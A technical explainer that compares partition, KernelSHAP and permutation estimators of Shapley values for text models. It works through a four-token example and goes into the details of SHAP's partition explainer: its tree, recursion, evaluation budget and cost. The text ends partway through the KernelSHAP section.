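# Partition, kernel and permutation estimators of Shapley values for text models: cost and accuracy

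## What a Shapley explanation of a text model computes

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the early 1950s. Machine-learning researchers later used them to explain predictions, treating the parts of an input as the players and the model's output as the payoff. For a text model, the explanation is a list of scores, one per token (usually a word or a fragment of a word). A score of 0.8 for "good" in a film review means that revealing "good" raised the output by 0.8 on average, over all the orders in which the review's tokens could be revealed one by one.

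Exact scores can be computed only for short texts, because the number of model runs doubles with each added token. Practitioners therefore use estimators, many of them from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), an open-source library that grew out of a 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee. Three common choices are the library's partition explainer, KernelSHAP and permutation sampling. They do not all estimate the same quantity, so comparing their speed or accuracy requires first defining what each one estimates.

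### From a text to a value function

All three methods need only the number a model outputs for a text, not the model's weights. N denotes the set of all n tokens in the text. A coalition S is a subset of N that stays visible while the other tokens are deleted or replaced with a placeholder. The value function v assigns to each coalition S the number v(S) that the model outputs for the masked text. Running the model once on one masked text is a model evaluation, the unit people use to measure how much computation an explanation takes.

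In the SHAP library, the user supplies the model as one function and the hiding rule as another. The second function, called a masker in the SHAP documentation, takes the input and a string of zeros and ones and returns the masked input. If a masker returns several masked versions for one coalition, the library averages the model's outputs over them. A masker that uses a fixed placeholder returns a single text, so each coalition requires one model evaluation.

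The user has to choose a single number as the output to explain. For a sentiment classifier, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the logit of the positive class, the model's raw score before conversion into a probability. In the paper's example, "Her acting never fails to impress", hiding "never" changes the score from positive to negative.

The same method applies to language models that generate text, since at each step they assign a probability to every token in their vocabulary. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a post in the newsletter Mindful Modeler, uses the prompt "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which splits into eight tokens, four of them fragments of the name. The most likely next token is "No", with a log probability of about -1.018, or a probability of roughly 36%. The value function can then be the log probability of "No", and each prompt token gets a score for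 how much it raised or lowered that value. A six-token answer would need six such explanations, or 48 scores. Kang and colleagues instead explain a single number for the whole answer, the negative log-perplexity of the original output, which equals its average log probability per token.

Some commercial interfaces return no log probabilities. Shapley values can still be computed by setting v(S) to 1 if the model gives a particular answer and 0 otherwise, but this misses any change too small to alter the top answer.

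### The Shapley formula and its axioms

The building block is the marginal contribution of token i to a coalition S that does not contain it: v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in output when i becomes visible alongside S. The Shapley value of i is a weighted average of these changes over every possible S:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

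Each coalition size from 0 to n − 1 has a total weight of 1/n, divided equally among the coalitions of that size. Few coalitions are nearly empty or nearly full, so each of these has more weight than a half-full one.

The same quantity can be written as an average over orders. Start with every token hidden and reveal them one at a time in some order π. Let P(π, i) be the set of tokens revealed before i. Then

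$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P(\pi,i)\cup\{i\})-v(P(\pi,i))\big]$$

where the sum runs over all n! orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value in much this spirit, as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition.

Shapley justified this particular average with four axioms, which *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) states formally. For tokens, they mean the following.

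- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the output on the full text and the output on the fully masked text.
- Symmetry: two tokens that make the same contribution to every coalition containing neither of them get the same score.
- Dummy: a token that never changes the output, whatever else is visible, scores zero.
- Linearity: if the output is the sum of two value functions, each token's score is the sum of its scores under the two, and multiplying the output by a constant multiplies the scores by the same constant.

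Shapley proved that exactly one set of scores satisfies all four axioms. This result is often the first thing cited in favour of Shapley explanations, but Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) point out in *Beyond Shapley Values* that the axioms constrain only the averaging, not v, and that no way of averaging can repair a badly chosen v. They illustrate this with the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where the two inputs are correlated. Under one common value function, the Shapley value of each input contains an extra term that depends on the correlation. Under another, each input gets its own linear term plus half of the product, which is closer to what the formula does. Both sets of scores satisfy the axioms. With text, the choice of mask is part of the choice of v, so two people who hide words differently are explaining different functions even if they use the same model and estimator.

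Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that efficiency is the only axiom that matters for explaining models, because it ties the scores to the quantity under study. That seems right for reading a single explanation. The other axioms are still useful in practice because they describe what is lost when a method departs from the Shapley value.

Under the subset formula, scoring one token exactly requires its marginal contribution to all $2^{n-1}$ coalitions of the other tokens, and scoring all n tokens requires v(S) for each of the $2^n$ subsets of N. Four tokens need 16 evaluations, and 20 tokens need 1,048,576. At 30 tokens, about the length of a longish sentence, a model that handles a thousand masked texts a second would take more than twelve days. The permutation form needs just as many evaluations, because its n! orders contain the same $2^n$ coalitions.

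### Interaction terms

Much of what separates the estimators comes down to how they handle words that act together, and there is a precise way to describe such joint effects. The interaction term m(S), which game theorists call the Harsanyi dividend, is the part of the output that appears only when all tokens in S are visible. For a single token it is the change from the blank text, m(i) = v(i) − v(∅). For a pair, it is whatever the pair's output contains beyond the blank output and the two single effects. Larger sets follow the same pattern: take v(S) and subtract the terms of all smaller sets inside S. Written out in one go,

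$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T),\qquad v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}m(T)$$

The second equation inverts the first and recovers the output for any set of visible tokens by summing the terms of all its subsets. The order of a term is the number of tokens in S. The empty set contributes m(∅) = v(∅), a constant that is not attributed to any token.

In these terms the Shapley value takes a very simple form:

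$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

Each interaction term is split equally among the tokens that take part in it. When tokens are revealed one by one, the term m(S) enters the output when the last member of S becomes visible, and the permutation formula assigns the whole term to that token. Each member of S is last in a fraction 1/|S| of the orders, so its average share is m(S)/|S|. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) derives the same result from the subset formula, starting from the fact that adding a token to a coalition switches on only the terms that contain that token and whose other tokens are already in the coalition.

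In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) measured interaction terms on a real model, a version of the language model BERT trained to judge film reviews. The sentence was again "Her acting never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative term, while the term for the pair was strongly positive. All the terms summed to 0.98, and masking "never" changed the output to -0.96. A list of Shapley values cannot show this structure because it gives only one number per word, which combines the word's own effect with its share of every joint effect.

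Measuring all the terms takes $2^n$ evaluations, as do exact Shapley values. Estimation is feasible because most terms seem to be small. Kang and colleagues computed the full set for three kinds of model, two of them BERT text models, with about 20 input features each. A few thousand of the roughly one million terms were enough to reproduce the outputs almost perfectly, and low-order terms sufficed in nearly all cases. The finding covers only inputs short enough for exhaustive computation, so applying it to a text of 500 tokens is a plausible extrapolation.

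The size of the interactions also depends on the scale of the output. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) defines two candidate value functions for generated text, the probability of an answer and the logarithm of that probability, and the two can give quite different explanations of the same model. A four-player test game from Mayer and Wüthrich illustrates the effect of scale. Each player has a fixed weight (-0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and -0.2), and the payoff is the exponential of the summed weights, minus one. On the logarithmic scale the weights add, so there are no interactions and the Shapley values are the weights themselves. After exponentiation the players interact, and the Shapley values become -0.603, 0.119, 0.945 and -0.240. Switching from log probabilities to probabilities may therefore make the Shapley values harder to estimate.

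### A four-token example

A small constructed example makes it possible to follow every later calculation by hand. No model produced its numbers. The text is "not very good film", with four tokens, and the output is a sentiment score that equals zero when everything is hidden. Only three interaction terms differ from zero:

- m(good) = 2
- m(not, good) = -3
- m(not, very, good) = 1

"Good" is positive by itself, "not" reverses it, and "very" softens the reversal, as "not very good" is milder than "not good". The value function assigns each coalition the sum of the terms whose words are all in it. "Film" has no effect, so the values of the eight coalitions without it also give the values of the eight that include it.

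| Visible tokens (with or without "film") | Terms included | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 |
| not | none | 0 |
| very | none | 0 |
| good | 2 | 2 |
| not, very | none | 0 |
| not, good | 2 − 3 | -1 |
| very, good | 2 | 2 |
| not, very, good | 2 − 3 + 1 | 0 |

For the Shapley values, split each term equally among its members and add up the columns.

| Interaction term | Size | not | very | good | film |
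|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | – | – | 2 | – |
| not, good | -3 | -1.5 | – | -1.5 | – |
| not, very, good | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | – |
| Shapley value | 0 | -1.167 | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0 |

The subset formula gives the same answer. "Very" changes the output only when "not" and "good" are both already visible, and then it adds 1. The coalitions that meet this condition are {not, good}, with weight 1/12, and {not, good, film}, with weight 1/4. The weights sum to 1/3, the score of "very".

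The scores sum to zero because the full text and the blank text have the same output. The words do affect the output, but their effects cancel. A word's Shapley value averages its effect over all contexts, including many in which most of the sentence is missing. Readers can easily mistake this average for the effect of deleting the word from the full text, which is only one of those contexts. Deleting "good" from the full text leaves the output at 0, yet "good" scores 0.833. Deleting "not" raises the output by 2, but the size of its score is only 1.167.

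### Grouped tokens and the Owen value

The Shapley value averages marginal contributions over every order in which tokens can become visible, so it includes texts in which half of a name or idiom is missing. The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, requires the tokens to be sorted into groups beforehand and averages only over orders in which the tokens of each group appear consecutively. While the tokens of one group are appearing, every other group is therefore either wholly visible or wholly hidden.

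Suppose there are g groups and token i belongs to group G, which has k tokens. Let H be a selection of the other groups and U(H) the set of all tokens in them. The two-level formula, which Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, set out in their appendix, is then

$$\Omega_i=\sum_{H}\;\sum_{S\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{g\binom{g-1}{|H|}}\cdot\frac{1}{k\binom{k-1}{|S|}}\big[v(U(H)\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(U(H)\cup S)\big]$$

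Both fractions are Shapley weights, one for the groups and one for the tokens inside G. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the computation in two steps. The groups first play a game among themselves and receive their Shapley values, and each group then divides its share among its members. The restriction reduces the number of marginal contributions to compute. Rashid and colleagues give an example with six players in groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}, where player 1's Owen value needs eight marginal contributions and its Shapley value needs 32.

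*Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Fulop, 2024) gives an example with three features, the first two of which are substitutes for each other. The numbers fit a game whose value is 1 when feature 3 is visible together with at least one of the other two, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. If features 1 and 2 form one group and feature 3 forms another, each group receives 1/2, because neither has any value without the other. The first group's half is divided equally between its two features, so the Owen values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

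Fulop considers the second set of scores more faithful to how such a model works. That preference is defensible when the grouping reflects something real about the input, but the game itself gives no reason to prefer either set, and both add up to the same total. The scores differ because the Shapley value splits an interaction term equally among its tokens, while the Owen value splits it first equally among the groups involved and then equally among the participating tokens within each group. Under the Owen value, a term shared by all three of Fulop's features would be split 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, even though all three are equally necessary to it. The Owen value therefore keeps efficiency, the dummy property and linearity, but gives up full symmetry, keeping it only between tokens of the same group and between whole groups.

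Groups can contain smaller groups, down to single tokens. Game theorists call the multi-level version the Winter value, which can be computed by recursion down the tree of groups.

### The three estimators

The partition explainer uses a partition tree, which is a nested and usually binary grouping of the tokens. It computes or approximates Owen values by dividing each group's credit among its parts. KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs, using the regression coefficients as estimates of the Shapley values. The permutation estimator reveals the tokens one by one in multiple random orders and averages how much each token changes the output.

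## How the partition explainer scores tokens

The partition explainer builds on Owen's 1977 paper and on Eyal Winter's 1989 extension of it to nested groups. Scott Lundberg added a recursive version to the SHAP library around 2020. Rashid and colleagues needed the formula for that recursion for their own image method, could not find it in the published literature, and derived it themselves. Until then, anyone who wanted to know exactly what the explainer computed had to read the code. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* that understanding how it worked took them substantial effort.

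The method builds the partition tree, then works down it from the whole text until it reaches single tokens or runs out of budget.

### Building the tree

For text, the masker, the function that hides tokens, also builds the tree. It starts with each token in its own group. A scoring function rates every pair of neighbouring groups, and the masker merges the pair with the highest score. This repeats until one group holds the whole text. Since only neighbours can merge, every group is an unbroken stretch of text.

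*shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, a Chinese-language walk-through of the code on the CSDN blog, prints the full tree for the sentence "What a great movie! if you have no taste." The tokenizer produces 13 tokens: nine words, two punctuation marks, and the two markers that it adds at the start and end of every input. The merges happen in this order:

| Step | Groups that merge | Tokens in the new group |
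|---|---|---|
| 1 | what + a | 2 |
| 2 | great + movie | 2 |
| 3 | if + you | 2 |
| 4 | have + no | 2 |
| 5 | have no + taste | 3 |
| 6 | what a + great movie | 4 |
| 7 | if you + have no taste | 5 |
| 8 | what a great movie + exclamation mark | 5 |
| 9 | if you have no taste + full stop | 6 |
| 10 | first clause + second clause | 11 |
| 11 | start marker + everything so far | 12 |
| 12 | everything so far + end marker | 13 |

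Small groups tend to merge before large ones, which keeps the tree fairly balanced. Punctuation is an exception and merges later. The exclamation mark joins at step 8, after the words of its clause have merged, even though it would make a group of only two with "movie". The start and end markers merge last.

The clustering follows the sentence's division into two clauses but matches the grammar less closely inside them, although a comment in the code describes it as aligning with sentence structure. It groups "no" with "have" instead of "taste", the word it negates, apparently because equally good pairs merge from left to right. The same pattern would divide the running example, "not very good film", into {not, very} and {good, film}, separating "not" from "good". Monteiro Paes and colleagues' own method instead uses a grammatical parser to split the text into sentences, phrases and words,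 and then breaks up only the most important units.

The tokenizer doesn't split any word in the film sentence into fragments, so the example doesn't show how the tree groups them. Users can check this for their own texts with the masker's `clustering` method, listed in the SHAP documentation, which returns the tree for any string. The check is worth making for texts full of names or technical terms, because if the fragments of a name fall into different groups, their scores will be hard to interpret.

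### The recursion

Take a group T that the tree splits into two halves, T₁ and T₂. Let Q be the set of tokens outside T that are currently visible, which we can call the context. For a token i in T₁, the recursion of Rashid and colleagues is

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)$$

The first term works out the token's score with the sibling group T₂ hidden, and the second does the same with T₂ visible. The recursion ends at a single token, where the score is an ordinary marginal contribution:

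$$\Omega_i(Q,\{i\})=v(Q\cup\{i\})-v(Q)$$

The final score of token i is $\Omega_i(\varnothing,N)$, which starts from the whole text with nothing outside it.

The weights of one half are the Shapley weights for a two-player game, in which each player arrives first in half of the orders. Rashid and colleagues derived this formula from Owen's two-level formula by replacing the Shapley value inside each group with another Owen value at every level.

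Every step down the tree doubles the number of contexts. On a balanced tree with $n=2^d$ tokens, each token sits $d$ levels below the top, so its score is the unweighted average of $2^d=n$ marginal contributions. With 16 tokens, each score averages 16 contributions, compared with 32,768 in the Shapley formula.

The same rule gives scores to whole groups. In context Q, the score of T₁ is

$$\tfrac12\big[v(Q\cup T_1)-v(Q)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(Q\cup T_1\cup T_2)-v(Q\cup T_2)\big]$$

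If we add the matching expression for T₂, the middle terms cancel and leave v(Q ∪ T₁ ∪ T₂) − v(Q), the full credit of the parent group. Splitting a group therefore divides its credit without changing the total. SHAP's documentation presents this as an advantage when features depend on one another, because the total for a tightly linked group does not depend on how the model behaves when the group is broken up. If an idiom forms one group, strange outputs on half of it can affect how its words share the credit, but not how much credit the idiom receives.

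### The example worked through

The tree {not, very}, {good, film} has three groups to split: the whole text and its two halves. The explainer splits each half twice, once with the other half hidden and once with it visible. Before the first split, it needs the model's outputs for the blank text and the full text, which are both 0.

| Group to split | Visible outside it | New evaluations |
|---|---|---|
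| whole text | nothing | v(not, very) = 0, v(good, film) = 2 |
| not, very | nothing | v(not) = 0, v(very) = 0 |
| not, very | good, film | v(not, good, film) = -1, v(very, good, film) = 2 |
| good, film | nothing | v(good) = 2, v(film) = 0 |
| good, film | not, very | v(not, very, good) = 0, v(not, very, film) = 0 |

That makes ten evaluations, or 12 with the two end points. "Not" appears in four contexts: the blank text, "very", "good film" and "very good film". Its score is the average of the four changes it causes:

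$$\Omega_{\text{not}}=\tfrac14\big[(0-0)+(0-0)+(-1-2)+(0-2)\big]=-1.25$$

"Very" changes the output by 1, but only when the other three words are visible, so it scores 0.25. "Good" adds 2 in the two contexts without "not very" and nothing in the two that include it, so it scores 1. "Film" scores 0. The four scores add up to zero, as they should.

The exact Shapley values were -1.167, 0.333, 0.833 and 0. The partition explainer's values differ from these only because of the three-word interaction, whose credit the tree divides between the two halves first. The explainer never evaluated four of the 16 coalitions, those with exactly one word from each half, such as {not, good}. It needs fewer evaluations because it skips coalitions that break up two groups at once, and on longer texts nearly all coalitions do.

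### The queue and the budget

SHAP's *_partition.py* handles each combination of group and context once for all the tokens in the group. This avoids most of the repeated model runs on the same masked texts that following the recursion separately for each token would require. The program starts with the blank text and the full text, then keeps a queue of work items. Each item holds a group, its context, the output with the group hidden, the output with the group visible, and a weight. The first item's group is the whole text, and its weight is 1.

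The program repeats these steps:

1. Take the item at the front of the queue.
2. If its group is a single token, add the change in output, multiplied by the weight, to that token's score.
3. Otherwise, run the model twice: once with the left half added to the context and once with the right half added.
4. Put four new items in the queue, each with half the weight: the left half with its sibling hidden, the left half with its sibling visible, and the same two for the right half.

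Two runs are enough for four new items because the old item already contains the other two outputs.

The code sorts the queue by the size of the change in output multiplied by the weight, largest first. If the user requests several outputs at once, such as every class of a classifier, the code uses the largest change among them. A group that matters a lot for one class can then use model evaluations that would have helped explain another, so it makes sense to request only the outputs of interest.

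In the example, the first split produces two items with priority 1: "good film" with nothing around it, and "not very" next to "good film". The other two have priority 0. After splitting the first two, the program has used eight evaluations and already has the final scores, because the remaining items contain nothing to divide. The ordering works as intended here, but it can fail when the words in a group cancel one another, because the priority measures the group's net change and is therefore low. The whole text in this example is such a group, since the blank and full texts have the same output. It gets split only because it is the first item and there are no others to choose from.

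Rashid and colleagues give pseudo-code that they consider conceptually equivalent to SHAP's explainer, but their queue orders items by weight alone. The order makes no difference if the budget is large enough for the algorithm to finish. If it isn't, the two versions will split different groups and return different scores, so results from one may not hold for the other.

Another way to save evaluations is to drop unpromising groups altogether. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) describes such a method for images, called h-Shap. It divides each region into four, explores only the regions it judges relevant, and needs a number of evaluations that grows with the logarithm of the number of features. It relies on an assumption from multiple-instance learning, roughly that an image counts as positive when at least one of its parts does. This assumption easily fails for text,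 where "not good" isn't positive even though it contains the positive word "good".

The argument `max_evals` in *_partition.py* sets the budget, which is 500 evaluations by default. The two end points count towards it, which leaves 498 for splitting. When the budget runs out, each remaining item's credit stays with its group. A second routine then passes this credit down the tree, giving each half a share in proportion to its token count, so every token in the group gets an equal amount. If the run on "not very good film" ended after the first split, "not" and "very" would get -0.5 each, and "good" and "film" would get 0.5 each.

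The scores that the CSDN walk-through prints for the film sentence have this pattern:

| Tokens | Score of each token |
|---|---|
| what, a | 1.220 |
| great, movie | 3.894 |
| exclamation mark | 0.245 |
| if, you, have, no, taste, full stop | -0.167 |
| start and end markers | 0 |

The scores within each row are identical to every printed digit, as expected from equal sharing. The run measured the effect of the clause containing "if" and "taste" and divided it by six, so their equal scores don't show that the two words matter equally to the model. The 13 scores still add up to the correct total of 9.468, the difference between the output on the full text (8.777) and on the blank text (-0.691).

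Shared credit is harder to spot when the program splits a group in some contexts but not in others, because the group's tokens then get different scores that still contain a shared portion. The code returns the credits from before sharing as `hierarchical_values`. A non-zero entry for a group there means that some of its tokens' credit was divided among them rather than measured for each token.

The explainer adds new items to the queue only after the model has processed a whole batch of masked texts, so larger batches follow the priority order less closely. Changing the batch size can therefore change the scores when the limit on model evaluations is low.

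Repeated runs of the partition explainer should normally agree when the model is deterministic. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) tested this on two deterministic detectors, and SHAP's partition explainer got a perfect score for consistency across reruns. LIME, an older method that fits a simple model to a new set of randomly masked texts for each explanation, did not. SHAP's queue uses randomness only to break ties between items of equal priority, which can affect the result only if the budget runs out in the middle of a tie. Consistency is little evidence of accuracy, because a poor tree gives the same poor grouping on every run.

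### Cost on a balanced tree

Let a(d) be the number of evaluations needed to split a balanced tree of depth d completely, not counting the two end points. The first split takes two evaluations and creates four work items, each with a tree of depth d − 1 below it. Therefore

$$a(d)=4\,a(d-1)+2,\qquad a(0)=0$$

To solve this, add 2/3 to both sides, which gives a(d) + 2/3 = 4[a(d−1) + 2/3]. The quantity a(d) + 2/3 starts at 2/3 and is multiplied by four at each level, so

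$$a(d)=\tfrac23\,(4^d-1)=\tfrac23\,(n^2-1)$$

The last step uses $n=2^d$, so $4^d=n^2$. Including the end points, the total is 12 evaluations for four tokens, 44 for eight and 172 for 16. The 684 evaluations needed for 32 tokens already exceed the default budget.

Rashid and colleagues set up the same recurrence but mistakenly print the solution with $4^{d-1}$ instead of $4^d$. For a tree of depth 1, their printed formula gives zero evaluations, although two tokens need two. Their conclusion about the growth rate still holds, but an evaluation budget based on the printed formula covers only about a quarter of a complete run.

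The partition explainer's cost has been described as exponential, whereas SHAP's documentation calls it quadratic. Both are correct. The cost is exponential in the depth of the tree and quadratic in the number of tokens, because a balanced tree gets one level deeper each time the number of tokens doubles.

For a short text, a user may prefer to finish the calculation so that no credit is left unallocated. They can raise `max_evals` or use SHAP's Exact explainer, which also computes Owen values when the masker supplies a tree. Its documentation recommends it for up to roughly 100 features with a tree and about 15 without one.

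### Cost on an uneven tree

In a tree of any shape, a group k levels below the top has k ancestors, counting the whole text. At each ancestor's split, the side that doesn't contain the group can be hidden or visible, so the group appears in $2^k$ contexts. Splitting the group takes two evaluations in each context, or $2^{k+1}$ in total. Deeper groups therefore need more evaluations, and an uneven tree has more deep groups.

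The worst case is a chain, in which each split separates one token from all the rest. The number of evaluations, excluding the two end points, then satisfies c(n) = 2c(n−1) + 2 with c(1) = 0, so c(n) = $2^n$ − 2. Adding the end points brings the total to exactly $2^n$, which covers every coalition. For 16 tokens, a chain takes 65,536 evaluations and a balanced tree takes 172. The chain uses as many evaluations as exact Shapley values require, but it still produces different scores because it shares interactions unequally among the tokens.

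Real text trees are nowhere near this bad, but they contain short stretches of chain. The film sentence is a useful case to count. Its eleven words and punctuation marks need 122 evaluations when split completely. Above them in the tree hang the end marker and the start marker, each alone on its side of a split, and each one doubles the work below it. The complete count, level by level, is:

| Level below the top | Groups to split | Evaluations |
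|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 32 |
| 4 | 2 | 64 |
| 5 | 4 | 256 |
| 6 | 1 | 128 |

The sum is 494, or 496 with the end points. The balanced formula would predict 114 for 13 tokens. A sentence of nine words thus uses almost the whole default budget, and three quarters of the evaluations are wasted. Hiding a marker has no effect on the text that reaches the model, so the same masked texts come round four times. The walk-through's author noticed the repetition while debugging and suggested a cache to remove it. The logged batch sizes, 2, 4, 8, 32 and 64, match the first five rows of the table. (The author wondered why there was no batch of 16. The tree has two groups at that level, so the batch doubles to 32.)

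The walk-through covers versions 0.39 and 0.40, and later releases may handle the markers differently. Readers can check this by explaining one short sentence with a large evaluation budget and comparing the explainer's `last_eval_count` attribute with the formula. A count much larger than the formula gives suggests that a single token is split off near the top of the tree.

### The fixed-context shortcut

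The cost grows quadratically because every split doubles the number of contexts for the groups below it. The `fixed_context` argument prevents this by keeping only one context. With the value 1, the program measures each half only with its sibling visible, and with 0 only with its sibling hidden. It then splits each group only once. A tree with n tokens has n − 1 groups to split, so the total is 2(n − 1) evaluations plus the two end points, or 2n, whatever the shape of the tree. The film sentence would take 26 evaluations instead of 496.

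A single context no longer divides the credit completely. If the two halves interact, their separate effects do not add up to the effect of the group, and the difference is

$$I=v(Q\cup T_1\cup T_2)-v(Q\cup T_1)-v(Q\cup T_2)+v(Q)$$

The scores of a group's two halves omit the interaction between them, I, when each half is scored with the other hidden, and count it twice when each is scored with the other visible. The code corrects the total by leaving I on the parent group in the first case and −I in the second. The routine that distributes leftover credit later divides this correction equally among the group's tokens, even when the budget was large enough to split every group.

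In the running example with the value 1, removing "not very" from the full text raises the output from 0 to 2, so that half scores -2. Removing "good film" leaves the output at 0, so that half scores 0. The two scores sum to -2, but the correct total is 0, so a correction of 2 is assigned to the whole text. Inside the first half, "not" scores -2 and "very" scores 1. These sum to -1, but the half scored -2, so it is assigned a correction of -1. "Good" and "film" both score 0. Each correction is then split equally among the words it covers, which adds 0.5 to all four words and -0.5 to both "not" and "very".

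| Method | Evaluations | not | very | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both contexts | 12 | -1.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| `fixed_context=1` | 8 | -2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `fixed_context=0` | 8 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 1.5 | -0.5 |
| Exact Shapley values | 16 | -1.167 | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0 |

"Film" never changes the output, yet it scores 0.5 under one setting and -0.5 under the other. The shortcut therefore violates the dummy property, and increasing the budget does not fix this.

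With the shortcut set to 1, a token's raw score, before corrections, is the effect of deleting it from the full text, because its context is all the rest of the text. With the shortcut set to 0, the raw score is the effect of showing the token alone. The deletion effect is useful to know, and measuring it keeps the masked texts close to real ones, but it is not a Shapley or Owen value. The tree affects the result only through how it spreads the corrections.

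With about twice the evaluations, a user could run both settings and average the scores. In the example this gives -1.25, 0.25, 1 and 0, the same result as with both contexts. They match because, on a tree that splits four tokens into two pairs, the corrections at the top cancel and the two runs together cover everything the full recursion uses. On deeper trees, the average is exact if no interaction term involves more than two tokens. Otherwise it misses contexts in which some siblings are visible and others hidden. The average takes 4n − 2 evaluations, more than the full recursion at four tokens (14 against 12) but far fewer at 16 (62 against 172). SHAP has no option for this, so the user has to do the averaging.

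People may have used the shortcut without realizing it, by copying a SHAP example that passes `fixed_context=1` to explain a sentiment model on ten film reviews. In `_partition.py`, the "auto" setting uses both contexts, but a disabled line beside it would have chosen 1 for text, with a comment about erring on the side of speed. Setting `fixed_context` explicitly makes it clear which option is used.

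### Changes between versions

The algorithm appears to have been stable in recent years. SHAP's current documentation lists the same central method, `owen`, with the same arguments as the older source code. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) mention no change to the splitting rule, the queue or the sharing of undistributed credit between version 0.44.0 (December 2023) and version 0.52.0 (May 2026). The notes do not list every edit, so this evidence is good but not conclusive.

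The older code in the CSDN walk-through halves `max_evals` before subtracting the two end points, so a setting of 500 allowed only 248 evaluations for splitting. *_partition.py* does not halve it. Published results that report a budget of 500 without a version number may therefore have used only half that many evaluations.

The source code contains a second method, `owen3`, but the function in *_partition.py* that produces explanations calls only `owen`, and no ordinary setting enables `owen3`. The unused method starts with a single context and adds the other for some groups when the budget allows, which looks like a reasonable compromise between the full recursion and the shortcut.

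The largest addition came in version 0.48.0 (June 2025), which introduced a separate CoalitionExplainer and the option of Winter values in the partition explainer. Version 0.49.0 (October 2025) fixed how the CoalitionExplainer builds its tree, but it failed to publish properly and 0.49.1 replaced it the same day. Version 0.49.1 is therefore the earliest worth using for the CoalitionExplainer.

Winter values also allow splits into more than two subgroups. For a group with m subgroups, Rashid and colleagues give a recursion that averages each subgroup's effect over every subset of its siblings, with Shapley weights. This treats the subgroups symmetrically. Three sentences of a review could be siblings, whereas a binary tree has to pair two of them first. The number of evaluations rises quickly with m, because one split in one context needs the output for every combination of subgroups. Two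 of these outputs are already known, which leaves $2^m - 2$ new evaluations: two for a binary split, six for three subgroups and 1,022 for ten. Splitting a text into ten sentences at once would therefore exceed the default budget before the explainer had split any of the sentences.

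## How KernelSHAP and permutation sampling score tokens

KernelSHAP and the permutation estimator both estimate the ordinary Shapley value, and neither needs a partition tree. Each runs the model on a random sample of coalitions, so the scores contain sampling error. For example, KernelSHAP's scores for a BERT model can change noticeably with the random seed. Running the model on more coalitions reduces this error at a rate predicted by theory.

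### KernelSHAP as a regression

For one text, KernelSHAP replaces the model with an additive formula: start from the output on the blank text and add a fixed amount $\phi_i$ for every visible token. If tokens interact, no such formula reproduces all the outputs, so the method looks for the best fit:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<n}w(|S|)\Big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

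$$w(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

The constraint enforces efficiency and handles the full text, for which the weight formula would divide by zero. With these weights, the best-fitting amounts are exactly the Shapley values. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) trace this result to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues. Lundberg and Lee based KernelSHAP on this result in 2017.

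Solving the problem over all coalitions gives a formula that helps to explain much of what follows:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N}c_i(S)\,v(S),\qquad c_i(S)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{|S|\binom{n}{|S|}}&\text{if } i\in S\\[2ex]-\dfrac{1}{(n-|S|)\binom{n}{|S|}}&\text{if } i\notin S\end{cases}$$

Outputs with the token visible count positively toward its score, and outputs with it hidden count negatively. In "not very good film", the coalitions with "not" contribute -1/6 and those without it contribute -1, which gives the exact score of -1.167. Every output is used in every token's score, so KernelSHAP gets information about all n tokens from each model evaluation, whereas a single marginal contribution takes two evaluations and gives information about only one token.

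### Which coalitions KernelSHAP samples

With a budget of m sampled coalitions $S_1,\dots,S_m$, drawn with probabilities p, KernelSHAP solves a smaller problem under the same constraint:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\frac{w(|S_\ell|)}{p(S_\ell)}\Big(v(S_\ell)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S_\ell}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

Dividing the kernel weight w by the sampling probability p corrects for drawing some coalitions more often than others. The original method makes p proportional to w, so w/p is the same for every coalition and can be left out.

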